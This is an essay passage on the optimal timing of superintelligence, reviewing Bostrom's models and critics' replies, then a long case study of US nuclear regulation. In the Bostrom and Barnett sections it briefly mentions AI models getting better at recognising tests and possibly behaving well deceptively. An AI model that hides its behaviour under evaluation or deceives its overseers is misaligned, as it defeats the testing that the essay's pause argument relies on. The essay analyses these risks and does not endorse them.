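Bostrom then adds three complications, and the table shows their cumulative effect. The "now or never" column follows from his formulas, and the waiting times apply to a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year.

| Assumptions | Highest risk that passes, now or never | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 50% |
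|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Plus a 3% yearly discount | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Plus life twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Plus diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting means giving less weight to a year of life the further off it is. At 3 per cent a year, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today, while the ordinary 40 are worth 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the ordinary one that people would be risking, so the best launch date is later.

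If life after launch would be better, the best launch date moves even earlier. This effect is limited because people have to survive the launch to enjoy that life, so it can still be better to wait for the risk to fall.

The last row accounts for the reluctance most people would feel to toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. Bostrom uses a figure from health economics that values twice as many years at about 1.67 times as much. This lengthens the best wait, most noticeably where it was already short.

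The 97 per cent figure is the least robust number in the paper, since an ordinary discount rate cuts it by more than half. The waits change much less. For someone who thinks the risk is 20 or 50 per cent and falling steadily, they stay between zero and about 11 years in every case.

But the risk that remains at the best date can be very large. In the last row, developers start with a 50 per cent risk that everybody dies, wait eight years, and launch when the risk has fallen to about 21 per cent.

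### Priority to the worst off

Many people think that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone badly off. Bostrom argues that this view (prioritarianism) favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from success. The old and ill may also die before a delay makes the launch safer. He doesn't calculate how much earlier the launch should be.

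Bostrom rejects the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from further years. That view would give more weight to the young, who have the most to lose from a reckless launch. He thinks old age is bad mainly because of the illness and loneliness that come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

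The argument assumes that the old and the poor would get the treatment. Bostrom compares life expectancy in rich and poor countries, but he leaves aside whether the country that leads AGI development would benefit more than others. In his models, the death rate drops for everyone on the day of the launch. Yet he also says that medical advances from slightly weaker AI would save few lives at first, because they would have to go through clinical trials and then reach people on a large scale. If trials and hospitals also slow down medicine developed by superintelligence, launching a year earlier would bring the cures forward by less than a year. Nobody can measure how many deaths a later launch would cause, though economists have tried to measure the deaths from slow drug approval.

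### Fast to capability, then a pause

In the models so far, developers can launch whenever they like. Bostrom's more realistic version separates the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists from a deliberate pause between building it and using it widely. He doesn't distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence.

Bostrom expects safety research to go faster during the pause, because researchers could then study the real system and use it to help them. In his scenarios, which use illustrative rates rather than measured ones, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first three to four months of the pause and 25 per cent a year for the next twelve. After that it falls by 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and eventually by 2 per cent a year.

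In one scenario, AGI is five years away, the initial extinction risk is 20 per cent, and research before AGI reduces that risk by 5 per cent a year. The best pause is then about nine months. If the decision-maker can also speed up development, the best plan is to build AGI at once and pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by four and a half years. The risk at launch is then 10.5 per cent, about one percentage point higher than the 9.4 per cent on the slower path.

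That looks worthwhile only because Bostrom assumes a burst of progress once the system is finished. At his rates, the risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years after that point, but by less than a quarter in the five years before it. Researchers plausibly learn more from a real system than from its predecessors. But if models keep getting better at recognising tests, a finished system could be harder to study just when studying it matters most.

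Bostrom also models a case in which nobody knows the initial risk and developers run tests during the pause. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep waiting if it fails. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. He adds that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers are willing to change their plans based on the results.

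He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom worries a lot about how a pause would work in practice. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless afterwards and make people less willing to pause when it would help. Bad rules may add paperwork and slow down useful products without reducing the real danger. Development may move to less scrupulous companies or countries, or into the military if the rules exempt national security. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance suddenly when it ends. Governments may also set up a surveillance system to enforce the pause and then keep it.

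He also fears that the regulatory ratchet could turn a short moratorium into a permanent ban. The people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very ill, he suggests, so they may always find it prudent to wait a bit longer. By the end of that wait, a younger group may have replaced them and reached the same conclusion.

How much he worries depends on who does the pausing:

- **A leading developer** could use up its lead over its rivals on extra precautions. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that current leads amount to a few months at most.
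- **A single government** could impose a longer moratorium, with more danger that it lasts too long. He thinks the danger is greater if the moratorium grows out of a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.
- **An international agreement** with inspections could reduce the danger of a military race. If it covered the whole world, though, a mistaken ban would leave nowhere for development to continue.

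He is more open to a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these failures. The list is a reason to design a pause carefully, but it doesn't show whether a typical pause would do more harm than good. It is also a problem for his own advice to develop AI quickly and then pause. Moving quickly leaves less time to build institutions that could enforce the pause, and the pause has to come when a company or country stands to gain most by ignoring it.

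### Should only the living count?

All these models count only people who are already alive. Bostrom calls this a person-affecting perspective and contrasts it with an impersonal one that also counts people who might exist later. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he took the impersonal view and reached almost the opposite conclusion. He argued that the future could hold so many lives that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would justify a very long delay.

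This was the main complaint when Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong. One critic compared the new approach to asking what someone should do if they don't want to die and don't mind killing other people. By the same reasoning, the critic said, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of living forever.

In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible mixed view, and that it helps to work out the parts separately. He also said governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on services for people today. The critic agreed, but said caring less about future people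 is very different from not caring whether any will exist.

Surveys don't settle whether extinction is uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills most of humanity. Stefan Schubert and colleagues found in 2019 that most people didn't think so when asked plainly, but far more did when the researchers described a long and very good future for the survivors.

A modest concern for future people is enough to justify a much longer delay in Bostrom's calculation, even without a belief in trillions of future lives. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan to make human survival more likely. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, his basic formula would then allow a wait of almost 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be about 6 per cent instead of 19.

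A related objection is that living people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to do well and the world to go on, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. He says people already find much of the world a mystery, and AI could help them understand it. He says the desire for the world to go on belongs in an analysis of existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), which he has set aside for later work that may never appear. This reply is candid, but it leaves out the preference that would probably matter most.

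Other critics objected that ordinary medicine, perhaps helped by weaker AI, might slow aging within a few decades without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify waiting longer. For a 50 per cent risk, the best pause is 15 years in one scenario where the death rate plummets before launch and the discount rate is low, compared with 1.3 years under ordinary mortality and his standard discount rate. But he treats such a breakthrough as a special case and doesn't estimate its likelihood, so his main results assume that the people who die while waiting had no other hope of a longer life. He could reply, with some justification, that progress against aging has been slow so far.

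### Häggström on consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts part of Bostrom's case but finds its conclusion abhorrent. He counts Bostrom among the people who most influenced his thinking on AI, and he agrees that the prospects for much longer lives would be excellent if superintelligence shared human goals. He is 58 and would be one of the beneficiaries.

He accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that it should hurry if only living people's well-being matters. The charge has some basis. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but in his abstract he calls superintelligence "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", without that qualification.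 He also writes in the version on his website that it "becomes clear" that launching reasonably soon would raise our life expectancy, whereas the forum version has "becomes plausible".

Häggström's more interesting objection is that a surgeon explains the risks and lets the patient decide, but Bostrom doesn't discuss asking for the patient's consent. Häggström thinks that requiring everybody's agreement would amount to a ban, and that the consent of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum. He guesses that most people wouldn't accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000.

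He has no poll to support that guess, and people's answers might change if they were ill. Delay also harms people who never agreed to it. In reply to a similar objection on the forum, Bostrom said that a patient who makes the final decision can still benefit from an analysis of the trade-offs. He also doubts that the real decision will come from a very legitimate process, so he asks how people might nudge it. But consent matters most when people disagree about what risk is worth taking, and Bostrom shows that the old and the young have reason to disagree.

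### Barnett's case for acceleration

Matthew Barnett is more openly in favour of speed. He co-founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI. He focuses on people alive today because he thinks nobody can predict how a policy will affect the world over millions of years. He says that people wouldn't enter a devastating war for benefits a billion years away, and that AI policy shouldn't be different.

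Barnett also thinks the argument of *Astronomical Waste* doesn't apply to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone could leave the planet permanently without intelligent life, but AI systems that killed everyone would remain and could build their own civilisation and spread through space. He thinks this would be terrible for eight billion people, but not the loss of the entire future. Someone who doubts that AI systems would be conscious, or that their civilisation would be worth having, will disagree, though Barnett calls the doubt about consciousness confused.

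That leaves a trade-off between deaths from AI and deaths from delay. Bostrom would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Simple arithmetic supports both judgments. A year of delay means about 62 million deaths, and each percentage point of extinction risk means about 82 million expected deaths. If we count only deaths among people alive today, a one-year delay prevents more expected deaths than it causes when it lowers the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point.

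This threshold is not very high. Barnett's case for acceleration therefore depends on his belief that the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and he expects AI to improve in the same way.

The comparison has two weaknesses. A plane crash leaves people who can investigate it, but the catastrophe at issue might not. Learning from use also takes time, which is as much a reason to release systems gradually as to release them sooner. Barnett also wrote that he saw no empirical basis for suspecting that current models' good behaviour was deceptive. The episodes that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating in 2026 make that view harder to hold, though they don't prove deception.

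### Is more wealth worth the risk?

Unlike Bostrom, who weighs lives against other lives, the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones mostly weighs lives against money in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his simplest model, society chooses how long to use AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity. Jones says he made up the risk figure for illustration.

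Society should continue as long as

(yearly risk) × (value of a year of life) ≤ (yearly growth)

with the value of a year of life measured in years' worth of consumption. For an average American it is about 6, because economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and consumption is around $40,000. With growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, society should stop once the value of a year of life has risen to 10. It rises because richer people have more to lose by dying and less use for an extra dollar.

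The answer depends on how quickly that extra dollar loses its value:

- **Slowly.** If each doubling of consumption always brings the same gain in well-being (logarithmic utility), consumption has to grow 55-fold before the value of a year of life reaches 10. That takes 40 years of AI use, with a total extinction risk of one in three.
- **Quickly.** With a more sharply curved function that economists also use, well-being has a ceiling that no amount of money can break through. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the total risk is 4 per cent.

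If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society shouldn't use AI at all in either case. Jones also points out that poor people, to whom extra money matters more, would rationally accept more risk than rich people.

Jones finds one major exception. If AI also lengthens lives, people can rationally accept large risks even if they care little about extra money, because they are then risking years of life to gain more years of life. Jones's cautious results and Bostrom's bold ones therefore differ mainly in whether they assume AI will deliver radically longer lives or just more wealth.

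In Jones's model, society can choose when to stop, but it can't pause to make AI safer. Houlden (2024) added that option in *'The AI Dilemma'*. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pauses. With the corrected code, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

### Can going faster lower the total risk?

Jones's model assumes that halting development carries no risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) drops that assumption. Philip Trammell is an economist at Stanford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI employee known for predicting superintelligence within a few years. They start from the fact that the world already has dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, and that a civilisation which stays at a dangerous level of technology for long enough will eventually have a disaster.

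If the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, the total risk is roughly the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the years spent there, added up over all levels. Suppose a dangerous stage carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe per year. A civilisation that takes 20 years to get through it faces a total risk of about 18 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for one that takes 10 years. Growth also reduces risk because richer societies are willing to sacrifice more consumption for safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, as some kinds of pollution have done.

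One assumption that matters here is that danger comes from being at a certain level of technology, which the paper calls state risk. But there may also be transition risk, which comes from the act of developing something new, such as switching on an AI system whose effects nobody knows. If each experiment is equally dangerous whenever it happens, doing experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. If experiments are more dangerous in quick succession, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from the last one, going faster increases the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say, in a passage from the paper quoted in 2PML's *Strategy* (2026), that this can limit the safest rate of growth, though that rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

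The other assumption is that safety policy responds well to the technology. In conference slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology moves. If technology grows slowly enough, the total risk stays limited and civilisation may survive indefinitely. If it grows faster than the measures can offset, the risks add up without limit and disaster is certain in the end. This is the pacing problem in mathematical form. The more strongly accelerationists believe that governments can't adapt, the less this model supports their case for going faster.

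Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote in the December 2025 version of their paper that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Advocates of speed have welcomed the argument. Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration* uses the earlier version to suggest that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. But that version concerned a case where all technology speeds up, including vaccines and other protections as well as the dangers. Speeding up AI alone would lower the total risk only if AI safety kept pace.

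## Nuclear power in the United States

Nuclear power is the most commonly cited example of a regulatory ratchet. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that both promoted and regulated the industry, expected reactors to supply over half of American electricity by 2000. They supplied about a fifth. Utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered no more for almost three decades. Accelerationists tend to see nuclear power as a clean, safe technology that regulators made too expensive to build, and they fear the same will happen to AI.

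Some nuclear rules limit the radiation that workers and neighbours receive while a plant runs normally, and others are meant to prevent accidents. The radiation rules are the clearest example of how a ratchet can work, but the accident rules probably cost far more.

### Why there is no natural place to stop

American radiation rules assume that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, and that no dose is too low to do harm. This is the *linear no-threshold model*. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, reports an official estimate that an extra 100 millirem a year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 per cent to 20.35 per cent. For comparison, a chest X-ray gives about 10 millirem, and the average American gets about 620 a year from natural and artificial sources. Over 70 years, 100 millirem a year comes to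 7 rem (a rem is 1,000 millirem), so the model amounts to

added risk of dying of cancer = 0.05 percentage points × dose in rem

A tenth of the dose carries a tenth of the risk, and only a dose of zero carries none.

The evidence for this assumption comes largely from survivors of the atomic bombs, many of whom received high doses. Below about 10 rem, an effect is hard to detect because so many people die of cancer anyway. But according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), two large continuing studies of radiation workers have so far found a linear relationship for some cancers even at low doses.

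If no dose is certainly harmless, it makes sense to reduce doses wherever that is cheap. Since 1971 American rules have therefore told operators to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the regulation of civilian reactors in 1975, caps a worker's dose at 5 rem a year and a member of the public's at 0.1 rem. ALARA applies below those caps, and this is where the ratchet can start to turn:

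1. Every dose above zero carries some risk on paper, so there is always another reduction to consider.
2. Operators must make the reductions that are reasonable, but the regulation gives no figure for what counts as reasonable.
3. Once one plant adopts a measure, the measure is obviously achievable, and an inspector can ask why other plants haven't adopted it.
4. If a plant becomes cheaper to build or run, its owner can afford more protection. A reduction that used to look unreasonable no longer does.
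5. Dropping an old measure would raise the dose slightly, so on paper it would cost lives, and officials would get the blame.

Jack Devanney, an engineer who wants much more nuclear power, states the fourth step most strongly in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020). He argues that nuclear electricity can never become cheaper than its competitors under such a rule, because regulators can treat any cost advantage as money to spend on safety.

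In theory, a plant can stop reducing doses once further reductions cost more than they are worth. In 2022 the NRC valued each rem of avoided dose at $5,200. By the formula above, this equals roughly $10 million per death prevented, in line with the values other American agencies use. If a shield costs $1 million and saves workers 20 rem over its lifetime, the benefit is worth only $104,000, so the plant can reasonably do without it.

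In practice, operators often went further. In a July 2026 proposal to drop ALARA, the NRC admitted that plants were generally willing to spend far more than its own figure. It also said that people had often applied the standards "without a reasonable stopping point", and that the threat of enforcement encouraged them to reduce doses by rote.

The NRC made this admission after the president had ordered it to reconsider the rule, so it should be read with some caution. In 2021 the agency had refused petitions to abolish ALARA, arguing that the rule required only reasonable measures, not an absolute minimum. But some experts outside the agency also say that practice drifted from that standard. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Pappas that people drove doses as low as possible and that "the 'reasonable' part got lost".

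The NRC repeatedly refused to tighten its best-known radiation limit, the cap on workers' annual dose, even as practice below that cap kept getting stricter. International advisers recommended in 1990 that workers receive no more than 2 rem a year on average. The NRC declined to adopt that limit in 1991, and its commissioners again rejected a lower limit in 2012. In 2016 the agency dropped a broader revision after most commenters doubted that the benefits would justify the cost.

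### Three Mile Island and Higgs's theory

The economic historian Robert Higgs offered a more general theory of ratchets in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In a war or a depression, the public demands action and the government takes on new powers. When the emergency passes, the government gives up some of them but not all, so it remains bigger than it would have been if its earlier growth had continued. During the First World War, the federal government took over the railways. It returned them to their owners in 1920, but regulated them more heavily than before. Higgs thought that interest groups help to preserve the new powers, but he also put a lot of weight on ideas, because people get used to a power after living with it for a few years.

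Nuclear power's crisis came on 28 March 1979, when a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material. The NRC estimates that the two million people living nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem. By the linear formula, that would cause one extra cancer death, in addition to the some 400,000 of them who would die of cancer anyway.

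The response was fast compared with the reforms discussed earlier. The NRC granted no full-power operating licences for well over a year. By May 1980 it had planned a long list of new requirements for control rooms, operator training, equipment and emergency planning, many of which also applied to plants already half built.

This fits the expansion in Higgs's theory well, but there was little sign of the partial retreat it predicts. The NRC simplified licensing in 1989 by letting companies apply at the same time for permission to build and to operate a reactor, but it left most of the new safety requirements in place. Higgs was also writing about national emergencies that changed the whole government, which are much larger than a local accident that changed one agency.

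Mancur Olson's theory of interest groups fits this case less well. Under the theory, the companies should have won, because a few large companies paid for the new rules while the benefits were spread over millions of people. One reason they didn't fight harder is that state commissions usually set electricity prices to cover a utility's costs plus a return on its investment. A more expensive plant could therefore mean higher profits, at least until the 1980s, when commissions began to make utilities absorb some of the worst cost overruns.

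### How much of the cost came from safety rules

Bernard Cohen, a University of Pittsburgh physicist who supported nuclear power, made the classic case against the regulators in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). One of his examples is Commonwealth Edison in Chicago, which paid $146 per kilowatt of capacity for reactors it completed in 1970 and 1971, and $1,880 for those completed between 1985 and 1987. Consumer prices roughly tripled over the period, so the real cost per kilowatt rose more than fourfold.

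According to Cohen, new requirements between the early and late 1970s raised the amount of steel in a plant of a given size by 41 per cent, concrete by 27 per cent, piping by 50 per cent and electrical cable by 36 per cent. Construction time rose from seven years to twelve. Rule changes during construction were especially disruptive because crews had to tear out finished work and redo it. He concluded that regulation had quadrupled the inflation-adjusted cost of a plant.

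Cohen's material figures are good evidence that the rules made plants bigger and more complicated. His fourfold figure is weaker, because he attributes to regulation nearly everything that inflation doesn't explain. He also repeated a view common among engineers that the extra spending had not made plants safer. Yet American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their potential output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s. Better training and maintenance after the accident probably contributed to this increase, though competition in electricity markets did too.

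The energy analyst and nuclear power critic Charles Komanoff found in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that the real cost of new reactors rose by 142 per cent between 1971 and 1978. The cost of coal plants, which had to add pollution controls, rose by 68 per cent. He attributed the difference to the nuclear industry's growth. If the risk per reactor stays the same, 100 reactors will have accidents ten times as often as 10 reactors. Regulators who want to keep the total risk constant therefore have to make each reactor safer as the industry expands.

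This mechanism doesn't require an accident, and the timing supports it, since costs rose fastest before Three Mile Island. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016), covers 349 reactors in seven countries, over half of all those ever built. Among American reactors that utilities started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident, real costs rose by about 23 per cent a year. Among those still under construction when it happened, costs rose by 5 to 10 per cent a year, although these later reactors were more expensive.

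Costs rose far less in France than in the United States, and in South Korea the cost per kilowatt fell by about half between the reactors begun in the early 1970s and those begun in the 2000s. South Korea's first reactors were imports of several different types. Its state-owned utility then settled on a standard design and built it repeatedly, often in pairs and with experienced crews, and costs fell by another 13 per cent after 1989.

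Critics have attacked the Korean figures because they come from the utility and no independent auditor has checked them. In 2012 and 2013 investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts, so some of the low cost may reflect weaker supervision. Critics also object that Lovering and colleagues use "overnight" costs, which leave out interest and so understate the cost of long delays. But even a large correction would leave a wide cost gap between South Korea and the United States. Both countries' radiation rules draw on the linear model and ALARA, so these can't explain the gap on their own.

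In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues used detailed engineering estimates to break down, by component, the rise in construction costs for a typical American plant from 1976 to 1987. About 72 per cent of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. They attributed roughly 30 per cent of the increase to safety requirements. Falling productivity on building sites was another major cause. Later plants of a standard design usually cost more than the first.

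The study starts in 1976, after some of the fastest cost increases, and it can't separate causes perfectly. If a new rule makes engineers redesign a pipe while the welders stand idle, part of the cost will look like low productivity. Regulation's true share could therefore be well above 30 per cent. Even so, it would be hard to reach Cohen's conclusion from these data.

### Demand, interest rates and unfinished designs

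Besides regulation, slower growth in electricity demand could also explain why reactor orders stopped. American electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year until 1973, doubling every decade, and utilities ordered plants on the assumption that this would continue. Growth then fell to between 2 and 3 per cent, and at 2.5 per cent demand takes 28 years to double. Utilities now had far more plants on order than they needed, and they cancelled coal plants as well as reactors. They placed their last reactor order of the period in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident.

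High interest rates raised costs further. A utility borrows for years before a plant earns anything, so the plant's cost depends on both the interest rate and the construction time. If a company borrows $1 billion evenly over six years at 6 per cent interest, it owes about $1.2 billion when the plant opens. If the same plant takes 12 years at 12 per cent, roughly what some utilities faced around 1980, the company owes about $2.1 billion. Regulators caused part of this increase by making changes that lengthened construction, and the Federal Reserve caused part by raising interest rates to fight inflation.

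Builders made serious mistakes of their own. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia received their licence in 2012 under the simplified procedure and were finished in 2023 and 2024, seven years late. Together they cost about $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion. Construction began before the detailed design was complete, which the NRC did not require. Suppliers delivered faulty or late components, and the designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. The NRC bears some of the blame, because a 2009 rule on aircraft impacts had forced Westinghouse to change its design.

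### The comparison with coal

If the United States overregulated nuclear power, part of the harm was air pollution from the plants that ran instead. Hannah Ritchie's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* (2020) estimates about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal and 0.03 for nuclear power, including deaths from the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. The coal figure relies on European data. *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation*, by Lucas Henneman and colleagues (2023), attributes 460,000 American deaths among people over 65 between 1999 and 2020 to soot from coal plants. That is about 13 deaths per terawatt-hour those plants produced.

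A large reactor produces around 8 terawatt-hours a year, so at that rate each one that replaced coal would have prevented about 100 deaths a year, compared with one expected death in total from the Three Mile Island accident.

Not every cancelled reactor would have replaced coal, since demand turned out lower than utilities expected and gas later took much of the market. Nuclear power's excellent safety record is also partly a result of regulation. The comparison with coal shows that the country should have been willing to accept somewhat more nuclear risk in exchange for less coal, but it doesn't show which rules should have been dropped.

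### Loosening since 2024

Until recently, the United States rarely relaxed its nuclear rules, though there were a few exceptions, such as the 1989 licensing change. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed the Senate 88 to 2, cut the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay and set deadlines for some reviews. It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation wouldn't unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power.

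In May 2025 President Trump went much further with Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale by November 2026 and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order was part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. The American Institute of Physics reported in spring 2026 that officials still expected to meet the November deadline. But the NRC didn't publish its radiation proposal, planned for April, until July. In September its chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the overhaul would continue "well into next year" (Murphy 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

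Some of the narrower rules are already final. In October the NRC decided that developers could support a licence application with test data from reactors built for the Departments of Energy and War. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026) describes this as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the order. A week later the NRC finished a rule on hearings in which opponents challenge a licence. These hearings often took years, but the agency now aims to complete most of them in about a year, largely by starting them while its staff are still reviewing the application (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). Neither rule changes the safety standards that a reactor has to meet.

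The larger changes were still proposals in the autumn. One of them would rewrite the licensing and oversight rules for existing plants as well as new ones, according to gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*. The radiation proposal would be the most significant revision since 1991, in the view of Holland & Knight, and it is the best test of the ratchet because it would remove ALARA altogether. The caps of 5 rem and 0.1 rem would remain, but below them operators would take specific steps at specific doses:

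| | Current rules | July 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Doses to the public below the cap | Reduce as far as is reasonable | No further reduction required below 25 millirem a year; operators may weigh costs and benefits above that |
| Radioactive releases from a plant | 10 millirem a year | 25 millirem a year, or more if the operator can justify it on cost |
| A worker's dose in one year | 5 rem, with an exemption needed to exceed it | Up to 10 rem, if the five-year average stays below 5 |

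The executive order had called the linear model flawed, but the NRC kept the model because it found no alternative with enough scientific support. It also reported evidence that any safe threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. The agency's stated reasons for the loosening were its experience with ALARA and the urgent need for energy, including energy for AI, rather than new data on radiation.

In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists accuses the NRC of accepting that every dose of radiation carries a risk and then allowing higher doses to save the industry money. Its director of nuclear power safety, Edwin Lyman, would instead improve the ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") principle, which he says already allows trade-offs. Katy Huff, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear office under President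 Biden, is more sympathetic to the change but had expected the NRC to keep the principle and clarify what "reasonable" means.

The dispute is about what operators will do without ALARA's pressure to reduce doses. Nieh says the change removes ambiguity without lowering safety standards, and the industry points out that companies have their own reasons to keep doses low, because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. But the 5-rem cap was tolerable partly because ALARA kept actual doses far below it. David Richardson, an epidemiologist at the University of California, Irvine, told Pappas that a worker who received 5 rem every year of a career would face an extra lifetime cancer risk of about 20 percentage points. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports a suggestion by Kathryn Higley, president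 of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, that the United States may need the lower international limit if ALARA is eliminated. Her suggestion seems sensible, since it would give companies a clear stopping point without letting doses rise very far.

Other objections concern the NRC's independence. Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025, and the agency is now rewriting its rules on a schedule the White House set. In November it also narrowed the role of its outside advisory committee on reactor safety to focus on new designs and the most important safety issues. The committee's chairman supports the change in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). If a reactor approved under the new rules had an accident, though, the public would probably ask whether politicians had rushed the approval.

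The reform also casts doubt on whether ALARA ever cost the industry much. The NRC estimates that its radiation proposal would save the industry $9.53 million a year, or about $100,000 for each of the country's 94 reactors, while a plant can cost over $10 billion to build. Supporters can reply that existing plants have already paid for their shielding and that the main savings will go to companies designing new ones. The NRC also left out benefits it couldn't quantify. But if radiation rules were the main reason reactors are expensive, the estimated savings would probably be larger. Accident rules, slow approvals and poor construction are more likely causes, and the NRC can change only the first two.

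Nuclear rules do sometimes loosen, although the government took 55 years to propose dropping ALARA. Reformers petitioned for much the same change in 2015, and the agency took six years to reject their petitions. It then proposed the change about 13 months after a presidential order. A future president could reverse the change almost as quickly.

### Haste and backlash

If accidents lead to tighter rules, accelerationists have their own reason to want fewer accidents. A company that skips a safety test may gain a few months, but if its product then causes a disaster, the whole industry may lose decades, including the companies that were careful. On this argument, reasonable safeguards are the best protection against a panicked ban.

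The early history of nuclear power gives this some support. In the late 1960s manufacturers sold reactors several times larger than any they had run, assuming the designs would scale up without much trouble. Regulators kept discovering safety problems while the plants were under construction, and those problems led to much of the expensive rebuilding that Cohen complained about.

In Germany, an accident abroad quickly reversed a loosening of nuclear policy. In 2010 the government extended the lives of the country's reactors by 12 years on average. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the same government reversed its decision, although the accident had hurt nobody in Germany and had not made German reactors more dangerous. It closed eight reactors within months and set a date for closing the rest. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Stephen Jarvis,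 Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, 2022) estimated that pollution from the replacement plants killed about 1,100 people a year.

An accelerationist could instead conclude from these cases that care may not be enough to prevent a backlash, since Three Mile Island did very little physical harm and still caused a strong reaction. On this view, it may be safer to make a technology indispensable before anything goes wrong. France began rapidly building standardised reactors in 1974. By the time of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, they supplied around 70 per cent of the country's electricity, and France kept them. People have likewise put up with millions of deaths in car crashes because they can't easily do without cars.

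This is a good reply if the technology turns out to be safe enough. If not, the same dependence makes the technology harder to correct, which is Collingridge's problem again. The reply also assumes that developers can choose the order of events. France was lucky that none of its own reactors had a serious accident while it was building the fleet.

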